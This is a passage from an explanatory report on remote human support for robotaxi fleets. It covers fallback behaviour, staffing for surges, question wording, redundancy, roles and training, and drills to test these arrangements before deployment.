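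The most detailed advice on large fleets comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) draws on visits to two operations centres, which it compares with airlines, hospitals, cybersecurity teams and space shuttle mission control. Companies in the industry supported the study, which may have made it less critical of them.

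Eight principles run through this advice and the incidents described so far:

| Principle | Main drawback | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the vehicle safe without outside help | Needs more capable equipment on board | Strong that it is necessary, weak on which fallback is best |
| Request help early | More false alarms | Moderate, mostly from pilots and drivers |
| Ask questions that are hard to get wrong | More questions and slower answers | A few incidents, with little research on wording |
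| Staff for the worst hour | Idle staff on most days | Strong that surges happen, weak on how many people to have |
| Manage the fleet as a whole and suspend service early | Cancelled trips and stranded riders | Mainly one well-documented blackout |
| Keep the failures of vehicle and supporter independent | Duplicate equipment | Strong in aviation, mostly indirect for robotaxis |
| Let people nearby intervene | Strangers could misuse the controls | Many incidents show the need, but few tests show what works |
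| Define each role and train for it | Repeated retraining as the software changes | Indirect, mostly from aviation |

### Staying safe and requesting help in time

Cummings, Koopman and MITRE all want the vehicle to cope without support. Koopman says companies must ensure safety even during a communications blackout. To prepare for a bad connection, Rudin and colleagues suggest that a car use more than one mobile network and send only basic data when the signal is weak. They also suggest that the company record signal strength across the city and choose routes that avoid gaps in coverage, although some trips would then take longer.

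A company can't meet this principle with one standard response, since the cars in the Wuhan stoppage should have moved, but the car in the Cruise crash should have stayed still. Military robots need yet another kind of fallback, because a robot that stops safely by the roadside may be easy to capture.

Requesting help early gives the person time to understand the scene. Rudin and colleagues cite a flight simulation from 2000 in which a system warned pilots 6 or 10 minutes before a possible collision. The pilots could change course in less than a minute but preferred the longer warning, because it gave them time to see whether the other aircraft would turn. Controllers in busy airspace routinely give less than 5 minutes' warning, with no reported accidents, so this preference doesn't show that pilots need 10 minutes. Earlier warnings also produce more false alarms, because more can change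 before the predicted collision.

A car usually has only seconds for a person to respond. A review of 129 studies, also cited by Rudin and colleagues, found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over from automation, with a range from 0.7 to almost 20. Using a handheld device added 1.3 seconds. These figures are compatible with Koopman's estimate that a remote person may need 45 seconds or more in a chaotic scene, because the drivers were inside the car and the studies measured when they took control, not when they understood the situation.

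Requesting help early works best in places where a company can expect trouble. Rudin and colleagues propose a database of past incidents that would prompt an assistant to watch a car as it approached a known trouble spot. For unexpected problems, they suggest a "soft stop", in which the car slows down while it waits for advice and pulls over if none arrives in time. The soft stop seems sensible on a fast road, though they don't report testing it.

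Neither idea helps a car that fails to recognise a problem in a new place. Rudin and colleagues suggest that staff could check each car periodically, as pilots check an autopilot. Checking each of 3,000 cars for 20 seconds every hour would take about 17 people, and each car would still be unwatched more than 99% of the time. These checks could find a car that has been stuck for a while, but would rarely catch one about to drive into wet concrete.

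### Asking questions that are hard to get wrong

Published advice covers screen design more than the wording of questions. Rudin and colleagues recommend a single window that clearly states the problem and shows whether the car has accepted the assistant's guidance. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, where alerts spread around the cockpit added to the crews' workload and made the problem harder to understand.

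Cummings gives an example closer to robotaxis. Some autonomous shuttle buses use ordinary video-game controllers, which can lead to mode confusion, where the operator misunderstands what state the machine is in. Cummings says this was a factor in a recent crash in Orlando.

The Austin school bus case suggests that each question should cover only one fact, and that an answer that could lead to someone being hurt should require more evidence. Both rules are plausible, but one incident cannot show how many errors they would prevent. They also have drawbacks, since splitting a question in two takes longer and getting a second opinion takes up another assistant's time.

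Some of the assistants' answers should also expire. In another of Cummings's examples, a Waymo assistant told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, when it had already turned red. Cummings blames delay and would like Waymo's assistants to be closer than the Philippines, but the time a person takes to think matters more than the distance. Suppose a light stays yellow for four seconds and an assistant takes two seconds to answer. If the car can ask at any point during the yellow, the light will turn red before the answer arrives about half the time, even with no delay in the link. The car should check the light again before it moves, or never ask a question whose answer can change so quickly.

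### Staffing and managing the whole fleet

Koopman wants companies to be able to add remote staff quickly during a power cut or an earthquake. Rudin and colleagues describe two ways to work out how many people a company needs:

- Measure how much looking, listening, speaking and thinking the work requires, and how often it overloads people. Then decide how much overload is acceptable.
- Give each person more vehicles until something goes wrong, then set the limit near that point.

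The US aviation regulator uses a version of the second method for commercial drones. A company proposes a number of aircraft per pilot and must complete a set of test flights at that ratio without a failure. The method is simple, but a limit set close to the failure point on an ordinary day leaves no spare capacity for a surge in demand. A robotaxi company would need to test with the number of requests it expects in its busiest hour.

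Evidence from hospitals supports keeping workloads down. One study cited by Rudin and colleagues compared ratios from four to eight patients per nurse, and found that deaths fell and costs rose as the number of patients decreased. Nurses look after the same patients throughout a shift, so this evidence applies better to supervisors who watch vehicles continuously than to assistants who take requests from a queue.

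Rudin and colleagues also recommend floating staff who move between teams, as nurses do at one Californian hospital group. This works when one team is busy and the others are quiet. In the San Francisco blackout, remote assistants and the staff answering first responders were overloaded at the same time, so floating staff would have had to leave one overloaded team to help the other.

When a company can't add enough people, it has to reduce the demand for them. Rudin and colleagues recommend a triage team for incoming reports and a person in charge of each incident, a system borrowed from emergency services. Shift leaders would decide on immediate measures, but a long suspension might need approval from senior managers.

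A company could suspend service sooner by choosing a trigger in advance, such as a limit on how long cars wait for answers. When waits passed the limit, the service would stop accepting trips without a manager's approval. Some suspensions would turn out to be unnecessary, but cancelling a few dozen rides does much less harm than blocking a fire engine. The blackout is only indirect evidence for early suspension, because nobody knows how many vehicle stops an earlier suspension would have prevented.

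### Independent failures

Aviation provides the clearest argument for avoiding a single point of failure. On the 737 MAX, false readings from a single sensor activated a system that pushed the plane's nose down. Investigators concluded that a system whose failure could be hazardous should not have been certified to rely on one sensor.

Rudin and colleagues apply this lesson to the support system as well as the vehicle. They recommend several types of sensor, more than one way to raise an alert, and a second operations centre that can take over from the first. Shi and colleagues' model of remote operation likewise includes separate safety measures for the vehicle, the network and the control centre. The model is conceptual, so it shows where a company needs protection but not how well any protection works.

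A backup adds little if the same event can disable both it and the main system. For example, two mobile networks may share a mast, and two operations centres may share a cloud provider. The backup's value depends on how often it fails when the main system has already failed, as in the earlier calculation of shared errors.

MITRE's advice conflicts on this point. Rudin and colleagues suggest that centres with the same function run different hardware and software to make a cyberattack harder, but elsewhere they recommend the same systems everywhere so that staff can cover for another centre without extra training. A company could do some of both by giving staff identical screens and running them on different servers and networks, though any fault in the screens' software would still be present at every centre.

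### People nearby, roles and training

Tandon and colleagues make the most developed case for letting people at the scene direct a vehicle, though the evidence comes from controlled tests. A thief or prankster may also be able to direct the vehicle, but a company could reduce this risk by giving strangers only simple controls, such as a stop command.

Those controls help only if somebody at the company is clearly responsible for answering the person who uses them. Koopman, Cummings, MITRE and BSI Flex 1887 all treat the remote job as skilled work that needs training. Koopman assigns a safety duty to each of the six roles described earlier. For example, someone on standby has to be sober and available, and a responder has to judge whether a car can safely move after a collision.

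Rudin and colleagues suggest certification similar to that for American airline dispatchers, who must perform every required task to pass an oral and practical test. Cummings wrote in March 2026 that no rules governed the qualifications of remote operators, but California has since adopted some.

Waymo tests its assistants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which are relevant to reading traffic lights and drawing paths. The company has not published evidence on whether these tests predict who will make mistakes. Training also goes out of date when the software changes, so an assistant certified months ago may not know how the car behaves now.

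Rudin and colleagues want assistants to learn the streets of the areas they serve, including the usual roadworks and places with poor signal. They admit that this makes staff harder to move during an emergency. Local briefings and good maps would help, but someone called in to an unfamiliar city will still be slower. The practitioners in the Böhm study wanted ground robots to be developed together with their drones. This would also make it easier for armies to train the operators together.

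### When more requests overload the staff

A car that requests help more often makes fewer wrong guesses but gives assistants more work. Suppose a fleet meets 6,000 doubtful scenes an hour and guesses wrong in 1% of those it handles alone. As in the earlier example, 70 assistants can answer 4,200 requests an hour.

| Requests an hour | Wrong guesses by the cars | Assistants needed to keep up | Requests that have to wait |
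|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 50 | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 67 | More than half |
| 6,000 | 0 | 100 | Nearly all, with a growing queue |

At 4,000 requests, cars that have to wait do so for only about 18 seconds on average, which the company may reasonably accept in return for 10 fewer wrong guesses an hour. But assistants also make mistakes, and if they get one answer in 500 wrong, the extra 1,000 requests add two wrong answers. More importantly, only about three assistants are free on average, so even a small surge creates a backlog.

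The best compromise is probably to set the threshold by how much harm a mistake could do. A car should request help about a possible school bus even when its confidence is fairly high, but could decide without help whether to wait behind a delivery van. During a surge in requests, the company could drop the low-risk ones first. Waymo did something similar after the blackout when it let cars cross dark intersections without requesting help, but those crossings are riskier than waiting behind a van.

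Rudin and colleagues share Koopman's concern about judging a fleet by how often it requests help. They imagine two fleets of identical cars. One asks permission to cross a double yellow line to get around a blocked lane, while the other crosses without asking because its company has tested the manoeuvre extensively. The first fleet makes far more requests, though both get past safely. The count is still essential for staffing, so regulators should see it even if they don't rank companies by it.

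### When checks block correct advice

Strict checks on human advice catch more mistakes but also reject more good answers. Suppose assistants give 1,000 answers, of which 10 are wrong. A lenient check that rejects half of the wrong answers and 1% of the correct ones would catch 5 mistakes and reject about 10 correct answers. A strict check that rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones would catch 9 mistakes and reject 99 correct answers.

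| Check | Wrong answers rejected, out of 10 | Correct answers rejected, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | About 10 |
| Strict | 9 | 99 |

The strict check catches four more mistakes but also blocks about 89 more correct answers. Each blocked answer leaves a car waiting, perhaps in a traffic lane, and gives the staff another question to answer.

A check on an assistant's advice may be most likely to block correct answers when they are most useful. If a car mistakes steam from a manhole for a solid object, an assistant can see that the way is clear, but a check that relies on the same faulty sensor reading will reject the advice and the car will stay put. If the assistant can always override the check, though, the check can't stop a wrong answer about a school bus.

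Here too, the company can vary the rule to suit the possible harm. If 100 of the 1,000 questions involve a serious danger, it could use the strict check for those and the lenient one for the rest. If mistakes are spread evenly, this would block about 19 correct answers instead of 99. But somebody has to decide in advance which questions are dangerous, and the car has to sort them correctly, which it could fail to do in the same unusual scenes that make it ask for help.

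### How to test support before deployment

Rudin and colleagues recommend practice in simulators and on closed courses, including exercises in which several incidents happen together. They point out that discussion exercises around a table mostly give qualitative results. Those are useful for finding out whether staff know whom to call, but a company needs live or simulated drills to measure how fast the arrangement works. Four drills would cover the main failures in this field:

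| Drill | How to run it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lost network | Cut the link for a second, 30 seconds and half an hour, at different points in a trip | Where cars stop, how long they stay there, and how long passengers wait to reach a person |
| Mass requests | Raise the number of simulated requests until the staff fall behind | The longest waits, the error rate, and the time until somebody suspends service |
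| Wrong answers | Feed the car mistakes, and feed it correct answers that contradict its sensors | The share of mistakes it follows and of correct answers it rejects, for each type of question |
| Absent staff | Remove part of a shift, a whole centre or the person in charge | How long requests wait, and whether somebody else can take over and suspend service |

The network drill should include a car losing its connection halfway through a manoeuvre an assistant suggested, when it may be in the opposing lane. It should also include a failure of the company's own servers while the public mobile network still works, which is one possible explanation of what happened in Wuhan. Switching off a car's modem would not reproduce a server failure.

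To test how staff handle mass requests, a company could start with the number received in an ordinary hour and work up to the 8,500 in the earlier power cut example. The test should include simultaneous calls from police and passengers, because those queues also grow in a real emergency. Accuracy should count as much as speed, because staff can keep up by guessing.

A wrong-answer drill needs many trials. If a car rejects all 100 deliberately wrong answers in a test, it could still follow about 3% of such answers in the long run. With 1,000 trials and no failures, that upper limit falls to about 0.3%. Most of these trials would have to be in simulation. Each type of question also needs its own set of trials, because a car that rejects an answer that would send it into a cyclist may still accept a wrong answer about a traffic light. The company should test its assistants too, by mixing recorded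 scenes with known answers into their normal work.

If an ordinary hour needs 50 of Waymo's 70 assistants on duty, losing 21 would create a queue that keeps growing. If half of the 70 are in the Philippines, a broken connection to that country would leave about 35 of the 50 needed.

MITRE's list of ten proposed measures is a good basis for scoring the drills. It includes how long vehicles stay stopped in the road, how often they disrupt emergency responders, how often crews have to retrieve them, and how long the company takes to close an area to its cars. For stopped vehicles, Rudin and colleagues prefer the full spread of times to a count of stops over two minutes, because in the count a stop of two minutes and ten seconds is the same as one of 40 minutes. Waymo published only a count of this kind for the blackout.

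A company should also combine the drills, since a single earthquake could cut the network, increase the number of requests and keep staff at home. It should repeat the drills after major software updates. Staff should not be warned in advance, because they would then prepare by resting and rereading the manual.
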